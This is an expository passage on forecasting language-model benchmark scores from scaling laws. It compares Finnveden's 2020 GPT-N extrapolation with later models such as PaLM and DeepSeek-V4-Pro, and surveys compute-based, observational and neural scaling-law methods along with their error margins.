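The record of released models can also be used to check an old forecast. Soon after OpenAI described GPT-3, Lukas Finnveden published *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which projected how much larger training runs would have to be for such models to do nearly as well as possible on the tests in the GPT-3 paper. Those tests included translation, factual questions, reading comprehension and common sense.

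Finnveden plotted the scores of GPT-3's eight sizes against their loss and fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves. He then used the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and others to calculate the model size and amount of data needed to reach a given loss. He scaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. Where a human score existed, he set the best possible result about 5 percent above it, so his target was slightly stricter than human level.

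He concluded that near-optimal scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more computation, and that a model would more likely than not reach them with five or six. He expected the combined effect of better methods and possible bottlenecks to reduce this by perhaps one order of magnitude.

The early results were close to the curves. PaLM used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden found that its average score was on trend. PaLM scored above trend on SuperGLUE, a set of comprehension tasks, and below trend on factual questions and on identifying what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden thought the overall result was slightly disappointing, because two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend drawn through GPT-3.

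MMLU is a useful check on the later part of the forecast. Finnveden's update named it as one of several much harder tests, though it wasn't among the original ones. The table compares his projection with the model that reached the expert estimate. In his scaling law, training compute grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.74, so the number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.74/1.74, or 0.425. The projected rows start from GPT-3's size and its 300 billion tokens.

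| | Computation, relative to GPT-3 | Parameters used per token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected minimum | 1,000 | 9 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Projected, more likely than not | 100,000 | 130 trillion | 40 trillion |
| The same, upper figure | 1 million | 490 trillion | 110 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31 | 49 billion | 33 trillion |

The forecast greatly overestimated the computation. At the price Finnveden assumed in 2020, V4-Pro's pretraining would have cost about $40 million, compared with $1 billion for his minimum. But the number of tokens was close to the middle row, and nearly all the error was in the size of the model.

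Smaller models became sufficient for several reasons. The Chinchilla law showed in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text. Mixtures of experts then let a model store a lot while using few parameters on each token, and better filters let models learn more of what exams test from each token. Finnveden had said he would not be surprised by designs 10 or 100 times more efficient within five years. But even a hundredfold gain in efficiency would only reduce his middle row to 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, about 30 times more than was needed.

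The agreement on tokens is partly luck. Under Finnveden's law, training text grows slowly with model size and reaches 40 trillion tokens only for enormous models, whereas DeepSeek used a great deal of text to train a model that takes little compute to run. The comparison also relies on a multiple-choice exam, and some of V4-Pro's training text may resemble the exam's questions.

### Laws fitted to many public models

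Finnveden fitted his curves to one family of models. David Owen fitted S-shaped curves relating average scores to computation for many families in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2024). His predictions for models with ten times more computation than those in the fit were typically off by 6 percentage points. The method works badly when all the models in the fit have low scores, because the steep part of the curve lies beyond them.

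On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, Owen's curve passed the human score of 80 percent at about 6 × 10²⁵ training operations, and the chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶ was 90 percent. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, models trained with those amounts of compute would use 14 trillion and 41 trillion tokens.

Computation is an awkward yardstick for models from different developers, since one may get much more out of it than another. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and others introduced in 2024, avoid this by estimating a model's abilities from its test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the method. It starts with a table of scores for many public models on several benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a standard statistical technique, principal component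 analysis, can summarise each row of the table in a few numbers, s₁ to s_k. These are the model's capabilities. The score on some further task is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k.

The constants b and w₁ to w_k are specific to the task. Within a family of models, each capability depends on scale at the same rate for every member. A family with better training text can therefore have a steeper or higher line relating capability to scale without changing the rest of the fit. The laws predicted scores on complex tasks, including some on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly, more accurately than laws based on computation or parameter counts.

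To get a token count from such a law, a forecaster has to work backward from capability to scale. Suppose that, in one model family, ten times as much computation adds 1.5 to z. Raising a score from 50 to 80 percent means raising z from 0 to 1.39, which takes 8.4 times as much computation. That requires 8.4 times as many tokens if the model stays the same size, but only 2.9 times as many if its size grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A forecaster can't determine from public models how scores would respond to text alone unless the family includes models of the same size trained on different amounts of text.

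*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) extends this work by fitting a curve near the top of the range of scores at each level of pretraining computation, using thousands of models after post-training. The curve is a statistical version of the upper bound from a single best model, and one lucky or contaminated result distorts it less. These high scores were much more predictable than the scores of base models, with a calibration error of 2.2 percent outside the fitted data. But the paper assumes that anyone can add post-training, so its curve doesn't count the tokens used for it.

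Because scores on some tasks level off or fall as models grow, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on the histories of open models. The network predicts the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the start of the curve and the model's losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped laws.

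A small error in a score can produce a large error in the estimated number of tokens. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in text, a 2-point error changes the estimate by a factor of 1.6, and Owen's 6-point error changes it by a factor of 4. Near the top of an exam's score range, where ten times as much text might add only 2 points, a 2-point error changes the estimate by a factor of 10.
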